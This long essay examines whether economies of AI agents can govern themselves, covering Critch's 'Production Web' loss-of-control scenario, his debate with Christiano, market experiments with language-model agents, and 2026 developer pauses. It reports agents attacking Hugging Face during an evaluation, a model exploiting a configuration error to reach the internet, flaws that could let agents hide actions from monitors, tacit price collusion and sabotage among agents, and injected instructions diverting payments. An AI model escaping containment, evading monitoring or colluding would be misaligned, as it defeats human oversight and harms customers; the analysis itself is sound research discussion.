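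The fastest variant takes a little over a year. A fictional company releases software for decentralised autonomous organisations, programs that make deals and hold money under rules written in code. By day 150, these programs have made deals with almost every major company. One starts building free houses on a huge scale, which delights the public and makes governments slow to object. In the second year, three of the programs begin covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

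The variants share a robust agent-agnostic process, Critch's term for a social process that continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one person, the others keep going and that person catches up. Whoever is in front chooses the route, but the people in front can change without changing the destination. Critch adds that talking the whole group out of going to the restaurant may be easier than talking one member out of it.

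In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course as a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. A firm that slows down to consult people loses business to a faster one. The economy returns to its course whether the firm speeds up again or closes. If Critch is right, people could predict that software will end up managing money even if they didn't know whether old banks or new companies would run it.

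One remedy is to give every AI system strong preferences against displacing people. Another is to reduce competitive pressure and help firms deal with each other more cooperatively. Critch thinks both are valuable and probably necessary, though he admits that more work is needed to define how much pressure is tolerable in a given industry.

He makes a similar point about war, imagining two countries that deter each other by threatening annihilation. One country's detection system malfunctions. In one version, machines retaliate automatically. In another, officers read the machines' output and have public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. Everybody dies in both versions. Adding a person to the process achieves little if the person has orders to do what the machine would have done.

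Critch wrote the endings of all the variants, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem. For the process to be robust in the real world, the pressure would also have to overcome opposition from, for example, courts, voters and customers who leave. These can be control loops too. Critch accepts that some agent-agnostic processes are good, and he endorses a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for market-like competition to supply regulation quickly enough. He also cites work on industries in which competition raised safety standards. The variants therefore make it plausible that the pressure could survive a change of participants, but they don't show how strong it is.

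### Where a loyal firm would turn on its owners

In the comments on Critch's post, Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, questioned the ending. They disagreed largely about alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what the person or group it acts for wants. Christiano asked Critch to suppose that a firm's AI does serve its shareholders. That firm would also automate, trade with the production web and produce about as efficiently as possible, and Christiano asked at what point it would use its resources against its shareholders' interests.

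Christiano argued that competition makes firms produce and save a great deal but doesn't determine what they do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned machines should work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for the factories. An aligned AI chief executive that foresaw a problem would presumably explain it to the board.

Critch replied that the board might have stopped holding such meetings. In his scenario, the board at first meets its automated chief executive regularly and corrects it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the software to act without them, even if the software warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and Critch called it a failure of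 bargaining between boards. He thought an additional researcher would usually do more good working on that problem than on alignment.

Christiano did not accept that such software was aligned. He considered it a central example of misalignment when an agent keeps its principal happy from day to day while drifting away from what the principal really wants. He thought the same of an agent that takes its principal's property and will return it only if the principal checks every day. A well-aligned executive would keep serving the board between meetings, so the board would lose little by meeting less often.

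Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree and that treating a number close to 1 as exactly 1 is unsafe, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a chain of decisions in which every one must be good and nobody can repair a bad one. An executive that gets one decision in 10,000 wrong will make about 100 mistakes in a million decisions. A company can survive 100 poor purchases but may not survive one disastrous weapons deal. Small misalignments matter most when the mistakes push in the same direction or cannot be undone.

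Another participant suggested that Critch and Christiano were imagining different check-ins. If a small team could correct the software in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with, as Critch assumed. If the correction took a large part of the effort that went into training the software, Christiano's description fit better.

### What it costs to preserve human values

Christiano also argued that preserving human values takes too few resources for competition to eliminate them. He estimated that if one person saved 95% of their income and everyone else saved 99%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. He added that taxes usually move far more wealth than that from people who save a lot to people who save little.

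The person who saves 95% loses even less in a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved. But the result changes a lot if the cost is larger.

| Fraction saved, when others save 99% | Growth of own wealth while the economy grows 10,000-fold | Remaining fraction of original share |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 6,900-fold | 69% |
| 50% | about 105-fold | 1% |
| 25% | about 10-fold | 0.1% |

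Christiano put today's global savings rate at about 25%. On this model, people who kept to that rate would become ten times richer, but their share of the world's wealth would be a thousand times smaller. They could still live very well if their property was secure, but they would have little power to defend it. Christiano thought insecure property rights and wars between blocs with different savings rates were the most obvious ways for competition to do harm. He wanted more discussion of the treaties that might prevent them.

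Saving is also a mild form of competition, because someone who invests slightly less falls only slightly behind. In some markets, a small disadvantage can lose a firm all its business. Suppose two firms bid for the same orders and customers take the first acceptable offer. If one firm answers in a second and the other waits an hour for a director's signature, the slower firm may win no orders, even if the signature adds only 0.1% to its costs. Critch's boards would have a strong reason to drop check-ins in a market like that, but neither Critch nor Christiano estimated how common such markets would be.

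When Christiano asked what advantage firms that ignore human values would have, Critch described two cultures that both want to preserve those values. A business subculture that cares mainly about efficiency develops inside one of them. The change is too subtle for leaders to negotiate over, but the gains add up, and the other culture copies the subculture to keep pace. Critch thought the production-minded parts of both cultures would cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves did.

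Christiano asked for a concrete example. He argued that if American and Chinese widget makers freely shared what they knew, each would do worse than a competitor that charged for it, so selection should work against sharing. Critch replied that automated firms might negotiate well enough to charge each other less whenever both would gain. That is possible, but it isn't the concrete example Christiano wanted, and they left the point unresolved.

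The researcher Carl Shulman objected that a handful of great powers account for a large part of the world economy and an even larger part of the AI industry. These powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. If their leaders had honest AI advisers, he argued, the advisers would warn them, and because there are so few powers, they could probably reach an agreement. Critch was less confident. He saw at least a 10% chance that competition between two or more cultures this century would make them lose control over technology, and that humanity would die out as a result. He put the chance of a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most.

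Someone else asked why the automated executives would not arrange the agreement that all the boards wanted. This is Krier's hope applied to firms, but it faces the problem of shared harms that Mailath and Postlewaite analysed, because each firm gains from the others' restraint whether or not it joins the agreement.

Christiano seems to have found a gap in the story, because pressure to produce doesn't by itself make a firm act against its owners. The ending requires either badly aligned AI or a violent conflict. But he did not show that well-aligned AI will be available, and he doubted that commercial incentives would be enough to produce it, because many customers would be content with systems that merely performed well in audits. His argument is also more reassuring for owners than for anyone else. Even owners may not be safe, as one commenter noted, because a company can raise its share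 price by poisoning the place where a shareholder lives.

Critch identified a reason why boards might give up control that they would all prefer to keep, even if the software never disobeyed. He did not show that the payoffs have this form, or that the losses would continue until extinction rather than stop once they began to hurt. The disagreement depends heavily on how much it costs a firm to keep people in charge, which neither side measured.

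### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) covers failures among agents on a smaller scale than extinction. It sorts these failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Krier and Hadfield, who also see promise in an economy of agents, are among its 44 authors.

| Failure | Agents' goals | What people want from them | Example |
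|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | the same | cooperation | two cars both try to make way for an ambulance and block it |
| **Conflict** | different but overlapping | cooperation | agents that share a lake catch all the fish |
| **Collusion** | often different | competition | sellers' agents keep prices high together |

The ambulance example comes from an experiment by Hammond and colleagues. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early language model, on the American convention of pulling over to the right, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Each rule was sensible on its own, but the two were incompatible. The researchers expect better communication to reduce such miscoordination as AI systems improve.

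Conflict and collusion may get worse as agents become more capable, because the agents' own goals are at odds with the outcome people want. For example, an AI assistant could book a table at every restaurant in town and let its user decide later. A more capable assistant would do this faster and more reliably. Conflict here means any outcome in which agents with partly different goals reach a result that is not Pareto efficient.

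A 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues illustrates conflict between agents. It had 15 language models manage shared fish stocks, pastures and pollution. Even the most advanced models kept the resource going in only 54% of cases. When one agent took too much, others often took more as well. The figure may not describe current systems, but the incentive to overuse a shared resource does not depend on the model.

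Hammond and colleagues define collusion as secretive cooperation at someone else's expense. When AI systems collude, intent may be hard to show, and existing law may not cover the conduct. Collusion could also defeat safety methods that set AI systems against one another, including Drexler's rival critics.

This classification supports Critch on one point. As Hammond and colleagues write, aligning every agent with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. Christiano had conceded something close to this when he said that an aligned system isn't automatically good at bargaining. But a conflict may only leave everyone somewhat poorer, without people permanently losing control. Hammond and colleagues add that AI systems could help settle disputes by finding new solutions, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators. They almost entirely leave out the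 benefits of having many agents, so readers cannot judge from their catalogue how often the failures would outweigh the gains.

### Did AI developers slow down in 2026?

AI companies provide a rough test of whether competitive pressure can be resisted. They compete intensely, and their leaders warn that people could lose control of what the companies are building. If no company can resist the pressure, we should expect none of them to slow down when doing so is expensive.

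Anthropic's conduct in February fits Critch's account well because the company, like the boards in his story, gave up a check that its rivals might not keep. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over competitors.

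Events later in the year count against the strong version of the claim, that stopping is impossible. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. Reuters then relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

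The chiefs of the four biggest AI companies also endorsed a slower pace, all within nine hours on 12 September, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had published an essay that day called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly agreed with him. Agreement was easy partly because so few people had to agree. The Production Web, by contrast, involves companies in almost every industry, and most of them would never have an alarming incident that made them reconsider. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), a wire story run by ABC News, added in its headline that putting the agreement into practice was harder.

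OpenAI's September pause was short. Training resumed on 1 October, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had barred internet access, tasked teams of agents with breaking out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Later in October two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

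Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. It had moved the start of its next model's main training run from November to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better security and alignment first and was not responding to an incident. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay of that length would use up half of a three-month lead. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety, security and similar work, while smaller research runs continued.

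A sceptical post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. The delay is probably real, though, because Anthropic had already told investors about it in October, in its stock market listing filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. Anthropic also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. But it released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, and the shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise is hard to interpret because index funds had to buy the stock that day, but investors do not seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss.

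The same post mentions a larger sacrifice. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. If so, Anthropic made this sacrifice for safety at about the time it dropped its pledge to pause. It seems to have been able and willing to give up some of its lead when it judged this worthwhile, but unwilling to commit to doing so in the future.

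Anthropic's new rules may be weak evidence of how much competitive pressure matters. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require a similar wait of 60 to 90 days from every leading company, four to six times as long as Anthropic is accepting alone. He calls the 14 days an experiment, so he may have other reasons for starting small, but fear of falling behind could also explain the shorter wait.

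Amodei also describes competition as a possible source of caution. When recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, those companies become more interested in adopting it, which would push standards up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but thinks that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence, encourages its rivals to do the same. He also considers the standards it hopes others will copy far too low.

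Most restraint so far has lasted for weeks or months, and each company has decided when to end its own. The companies now want rules that would bind them all. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), reprinted from Axios, describes several appeals made around the time of Amodei's second essay. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Microsoft's AI chief said there was no way forward without regulation. These appeals support Critch's view that the difficulty is one of bargaining, since the companies are asking the government for the agreement they have not made themselves. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement, only a voluntary accord.

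David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies could absorb its fixed costs and small ones could not. Smith had a similar worry about manufacturers. An agreement to slow a dangerous race can look much like a cartel agreement to restrict output, and the same rules could both reduce the danger and protect the largest firms. So we can't tell from the companies' sincerity whether the rules would be good for everyone else.

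Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, objects, conversely, that the plan does too little. He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement, whereas Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable. If Lifland is right about the time required, American law would not be enough. The US and China would have to make and keep the kind of bargain Shulman expected great powers to reach, without a court to enforce it.

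## What experiments with markets of AI agents have found

Critch and Christiano had no machine-run economy to observe when they argued about one in 2021. Researchers can now build and observe small ones, in which software buys, sells and sets prices. The earliest experiment of this kind used traders with no intelligence, and it still provides some of the best evidence for the optimists.

### Traders that bid at random

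Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people in a double auction with programs that submitted random bids and offers. They measured allocative efficiency, the total gain from trade as a percentage of the largest possible gain. Some programs could bid anything. Others had a budget constraint, so a buyer never bid more than the item was worth to it and a seller never asked for less than its cost. This constraint was enough to bring efficiency close to 100%.

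Suppose three buyers value an item at 10, 8 and 4, and three sellers have costs of 2, 5 and 9. The largest possible total gain is 11, which the market reaches if the buyers at 10 and 8 trade with the sellers at 2 and 5. Without the constraint, random traders keep going until everyone has traded. The total gain is then 22 − 16 = 6, or 55% of the maximum, because the buyer at 4 and the seller at 9 have also traded. With the constraint, nobody can trade at a loss. The seller at 9 can deal only with the buyer at 10, and only if both happen to name a price between 9 and 10. Buyers with high valuations can also bid higher, so they usually get the cheap items.

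Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, not from the traders' motives, intelligence or learning. If that holds for AI agents, their markets could be efficient even if the agents are not especially rational. But the result is sensitive to the market's rules. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the experiment and traces the high efficiency to a subtle, previously unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol. Economists also dispute whether prices in these simulations settle at the competitive level, which affects how buyers and sellers divide the gains from trade.

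The budget constraint is also an unusual assumption, because an exchange can check that a buyer has enough money but not that she values the item at more than she is paying. Gode and Sunder's programs were given the exact value of each item. An AI agent has to learn these values from its principal, and it may get them wrong.

### Agents that order dinner

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly at Microsoft, set language models a more realistic task in *Magentic Marketplace*. They simulated a market in which some agents represented customers and others represented restaurants or contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. For example, a customer might want crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music. Her agent would search a directory, write to businesses, receive offers and pay for one.

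Bansal and colleagues counted an order as successful only if it met all of the customer's requirements, and they valued a successful order at twice the average price of its items. If that average was $20, a customer who paid $18 for a successful order gained $22, while a customer who required live music and paid $18 at a restaurant without it lost $18.

Agents using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got customers very close to the maximum possible benefit when they started with the three businesses that best matched each request. The leading commercial models did less well when they had to write their own searches and page through the results, but they still beat a simple rule that chose the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored its amenities.

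Customers did worse when they had more choice. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. (GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better.) Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses was not associated with better purchases.

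Bansal and colleagues suspect that more choice led to worse purchases partly because the agents strongly favoured the first offer they received. The first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, while the third rarely won. In the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. Favouring the first offer can do harm when offers differ in quality, because an agent that writes to many unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear first from one of them.

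If customers' agents behave like these, a firm that waits for a director's signature could lose nearly every order, and a restaurant would gain more by answering faster than by improving its food. But the bias toward early offers looks fairly easy to work around. An agent could wait until a deadline before choosing, or the marketplace could hold offers and deliver them together. Neither remedy requires a more capable model, though someone has to adopt it.

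Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses cheat by using fake awards, invented reviews, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. The fake instructions often diverted every payment made by GPT-4o and two small open models. None of the tricks had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Resistance to manipulation seems to improve with better models. But the preference for the first offer appeared in every model, including the strongest. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

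### Barter without money

The agents in Magentic Marketplace had prices and a payment system from the start. Imas and Krishnan wondered whether agents would need money, since they can search and negotiate much faster than people. In their experiment, each language-model agent began with one good, wanted another, and took one action per round. It succeeded if it ended up with the good it wanted. Two agents could swap easily, but with eight to twelve agents, fewer than half of the transactions succeeded.

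Barter needs what economists call a coincidence of wants, in which each side has what the other wants. If each agent wants a good chosen at random from those the others hold, the chance that the good's owner wants something from that agent in return is 1 in 7 among eight agents and 1 in 11 among twelve. Agents without such a match have to accept goods they have no use for and pass them on. The number of pairs to consider also rises, from one with two agents to 66 with twelve.

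Imas and Krishnan then added institutions one at a time. A central planner improved the results only slightly. Allowing agents to issue IOUs didn't help much either, and the agents never came to use them as money, even though their conversations showed they knew money would be sensible. Finally, the experimenters supplied money and an exchange where agents could post bids and offers. Every market then succeeded, and the work involved grew only in proportion to the number of agents.

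This result counts against the most optimistic view, that agents would create whatever institutions they needed. It fits the more modest view that agents trade well under rules somebody else has designed. But the experiment is a harsh test, because people took much longer than a few rounds to develop money. A short conventional program can assign twelve goods to the twelve agents that want them, so the planner probably did poorly partly because of how the experimenters built it.

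### Bicycles, books and Anthropic's staff

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee's agent then had $100 to spend and negotiated with the other agents on the company's messaging system for a week, without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, and the employees handed over the goods.

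Participants generally thought the deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. These answers measure satisfaction rather than efficiency, since a person can be pleased with a trade and still have missed a much better one.

Anthropic ran three other versions of the market, whose deals were not carried out. In two of the four versions, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than those represented by Haiku. The same item sold for $3.64 more on average when Opus was the seller, and the median price was $12. One broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

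The participants mostly failed to notice the difference between Opus's deals and Haiku's. On a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Among the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This is a problem for Krier's hope that people will quickly abandon bad agents, because they first have to notice the bad service. If they can't tell a good agent from a poor one, suppliers have less reason to compete on quality. But colleagues trading ping-pong balls may not have looked very closely, and people would probably examine a mortgage more carefully.

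A sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), came closer to measuring efficiency. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. They also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each person's ranking with the one their agent would have given. The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the agents traded well and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

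In *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the 201 participants ended up with books that scored 0.55 on their own rankings, when 0.89 was attainable. Poor representation of their preferences accounted for 85% of the difference, leaving only about 0.05 for all other causes. The agents were in roughly the same position as Gode and Sunder's programs, except that the agents' valuations were wrong.

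Better search may not make up for this. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones", each a slightly inaccurate copy of the person it represents, search an unlimited population for a good match. When a match depends on many characteristics, even small inaccuracies matter so much that a person would do better by meeting just two people and choosing between them. Krier's agents know details such as how somebody feels about loud music on Saturdays and Sundays, and learning these would take far more than a five-minute chat.

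### The same agents under different rules

Chen and colleagues also ran their own simulation to examine how a market's rules affect what its participants earn. Traders bought and sold contracts that paid out if a particular dataset was released within twelve days. Ten people had strong agents, ten had weak agents, and ten traded slowly using only their own information. In most of the simulation, the traders were simple programs. But in six of the simulated worlds, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku 4.5 read news items and estimated probabilities, and software traded on their estimates.

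One comparison was between continuous trading, in which the agents could act before the slow traders in every round, and batch clearing, in which the market collected each round's orders and executed them together at a single price. With the simple programs, switching to batches turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 into an average profit of 9.2. The change made no difference when there were no slow traders, so the best rule depended on who was in the market.

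When the agents used Claude's estimates, batch clearing still improved the market's overall score, which rewarded accurate prices and penalised contracts settled wrongly. But it no longer protected the slow traders, whose profit fell by about 0.8. Chen and colleagues attribute this to Claude's estimates being more moderate, so that the agents no longer traded far ahead of the slow traders under the continuous rule. A protection designed for one kind of agent may therefore not work against another.

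The market also paid a monitor to find news about the datasets, and the benefit of having a better agent depended on how the monitor was paid. When the market paid only for new evidence, people represented by Sonnet earned 12.5 more per episode than people represented by Haiku. When it paid for every report, the monitor filled the record with repetitions, and the gap shrank to 2.9, give or take 3.9.

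These results are better evidence for the direction of such effects than for their size. Chen and colleagues chose every number in the simulation, describe the six worlds with Claude as a pilot, and did not isolate why the gap between Sonnet and Haiku shrank. The models only read the news and never bargained. Somewhat reassuringly, the researchers wrote down their predictions in advance and reported that the main one had failed. They had expected that tuning the monitoring and the settlement of contracts together would help more as evidence became more useful for settlement, and it did not. The broader finding also agrees with Goeree and Lindsay's experiments on people, where changing the rules of trade calmed an unstable market.

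### High prices without an agreement

The evidence is less favourable to self-regulation when sellers use software to set prices day after day. Hadfield and Koh's survey begins with an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020), who had pricing algorithms compete in a simulated market for a very large number of rounds. The algorithms used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each one kept an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. After each round it revised the estimate for the price it had just charged:

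new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

Here *α* sets how quickly the algorithm revises its estimates, and *δ* sets how much weight it gives to future profits. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes tries a random price, but does so less often over time.

The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the experimenters forced one of them to undercut the other, its rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices back to the higher level.

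This is tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices up without agreeing to do so. The payoffs of the two fishing fleets show why it can last. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 3 a day if both charge a high price and 1 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts alone earns 5, and the other earns nothing. If undercutting leads to low prices from then on, a station does better by keeping its price high as long as

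3/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which holds whenever *δ* is at least one half. In other words, undercutting pays only if the station cares less than half as much about tomorrow's profit as about today's. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes makes undercutting even less attractive, because the extra profit lasts only until the next check.

Assad and colleagues (2024) looked for the same thing outside the laboratory, among German petrol stations. Algorithmic pricing became available to the stations in 2017. The researchers could not see which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how they set prices. Profit margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted. If the software merely predicted demand better, stations with no competitors should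 also have benefited, so the pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. Petrol prices are public and change frequently, conditions that Drexler thought would favour collusion.

Fish and colleagues (2024) repeated the laboratory experiment with language models, mainly GPT-4. These agents also settled on prices above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. GPT-4 is now very old, but the problem persists in later models. Chen and colleagues cite 2026 work by Riemer and colleagues in which language models trained to reason colluded tacitly in pricing games even when told not to. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in groups of Claude agents. Knudsen (2026) reports in a Norwegian news article, *Testet KI-agenters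 «samarbeidsevner»*, that the collusion involved prices.

Algorithms may also end up with high prices for reasons other than retaliation. Abada and Lambin (2023) suggest that they may explore too little, and that forcing them to explore more moves prices towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) reach a similar conclusion about algorithms that trade in financial markets. Random price movements can make an aggressive strategy look bad early on, so the algorithms stop trying it and all of them trade cautiously.

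Suppose, for example, that a cautious strategy always earns 2, while an aggressive one earns either 9 or −3 with equal probability, for an average of 3. An algorithm tries the aggressive strategy twice and drops it if the average is below 2. A quarter of the time it loses on both attempts and never tries again, although the aggressive strategy is better. An algorithm that overrates a strategy after good luck keeps using it and discovers the error, so the lasting mistakes lean towards caution. If all the algorithms make these mistakes, they compete less fiercely and may all earn more, so their owners can't tell from the profits that anything is wrong.

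If prices stay high because algorithms explore too little, a regulator or a marketplace could require them to experiment more. Sellers have little reason to do so voluntarily, since the experiments would cost them money and lead to lower prices. If the algorithms have learned to retaliate against price cuts, more capable ones might sustain high prices more reliably. The response to forced undercutting in Calvano's experiment looks like retaliation. Poor exploration also seems a less natural explanation for high prices among language models, which were trained on a good deal of text about price wars before setting any prices.

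High prices are not inevitable in either case. Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Cartea and colleagues (2026) that learning algorithms with limited rationality can sustain almost any division of profits in which each seller gets at least what it could guarantee itself alone. They also cite studies in which an auction's format or a platform's rules affected whether algorithms colluded. As with barter and batch clearing, the outcome depends heavily on who writes the rules, and a marketplace operator that takes a percentage of each sale may not want lower prices.

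### From a closed test to an open economy

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, classify economies of agents by whether somebody designed them and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. They think we are heading towards a vast agent economy that arises spontaneously and has few barriers between it and the human one. In nearly all the experiments, by contrast, the experimenters designed the market, decided who could take part, made sure that buyers paid, and kept the effects out of the human economy.

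That control lets an experiment establish causes. Anthropic could sell the same bicycle twice and change only the model that sold it, which nobody can do in an ordinary market. Experiments can also show that something is possible, as Calvano's did for collusion without communication. They are much worse at showing how common it will be. In Magentic Marketplace, neither the customers' agents nor the businesses learned from one order to the next. In an open market, developers might correct the preference for first offers once customers complained, or businesses might learn to exploit it, and those that didn't might close. We can't tell from the experiment which would happen first.

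The experiments also leave out most of what worries the pessimists. They include no outsiders who could be harmed, for example by the fumes from a delivery truck, so an efficient result is not evidence that outsiders would be safe. Each experiment covers a single market, so none could have produced a disturbance that spreads between markets, as the flash crash of 2010 did between share prices and futures. No agent in Project Deal could use its profits to buy a better model or lobby for different rules, the kind of thing Critch's companies do for years to gain control. Tests can also fail to contain the agents in them, as happened in July 2026 when agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face.

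The most serious limitation of these experiments may be how short they are. Calvano's algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle on their prices. Assad and colleagues found that margins at German petrol stations began to rise only about a year after competing stations had adopted pricing software. A trial of several months at those stations would probably have found nothing wrong.

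## Whether correction can keep pace with machine speed

Hayek's market can tolerate mistakes if people notice them and gain by fixing them before the damage spreads. When one supplier fails to deliver, another steps in. AI agents could make such repairs much faster, but could also spread damage faster. The outcome depends on how quickly corrections arrive relative to how quickly the agents respond to one another.

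Suppose a disturbance, such as a run of mistaken orders, grows by 1% every time the agents respond, and they respond once a second. Someone who takes 15 minutes to notice the problem and stop it arrives after 900 cycles. By then the disturbance has grown by a factor of

1.01⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 7,700.

If an automatic rule halts trading after five seconds, the disturbance has grown by only about 5%. But the rule has to act sooner if the agents respond faster. If they respond ten times a second and growth per response stays the same, the disturbance goes through 50 cycles in five seconds and grows by 64%.

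Other traders can also correct a disturbance without a halt by taking the opposite side. If they remove 2% of it in every cycle, it shrinks by about 1% per cycle and is almost gone after 15 minutes. If they remove only 0.5%, it still grows about 85-fold over the same period. Real disturbances eventually stop growing because there are no more orders or money to affect, so these figures show why delay is dangerous but don't predict how bad a crash would be.

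### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have already had an accident at machine speed. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell roughly 1,000 points within the day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examines trades by more than 15,000 accounts in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. It also quotes at length from the official account by staff of two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

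At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on a day when prices were already swinging, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* notes that the company could have managed the sale manually or given it to a broker. Instead, it used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

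Under this rule, if the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program would sell about 900 in the next. This is sensible when heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers. But traders who buy contracts and resell them seconds later add to the volume without keeping any. If their trading doubles the volume, the program sells twice as fast.

The E-mini had many such traders. Kirilenko and colleagues classified 16 very active accounts as high-frequency traders. These accounts did about 29% of the day's trading but never held more than about 4,000 contracts, a small fraction of what the fund wanted to sell. They bought at first, but shortly before trading stopped they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further.

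Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in a 2011 draft that the high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse, and in a 2014 draft that they contributed to it without causing it. The published abstract reports only that these traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. That is still informative, because it was a time when someone needed to trade differently and the fastest traders did not.

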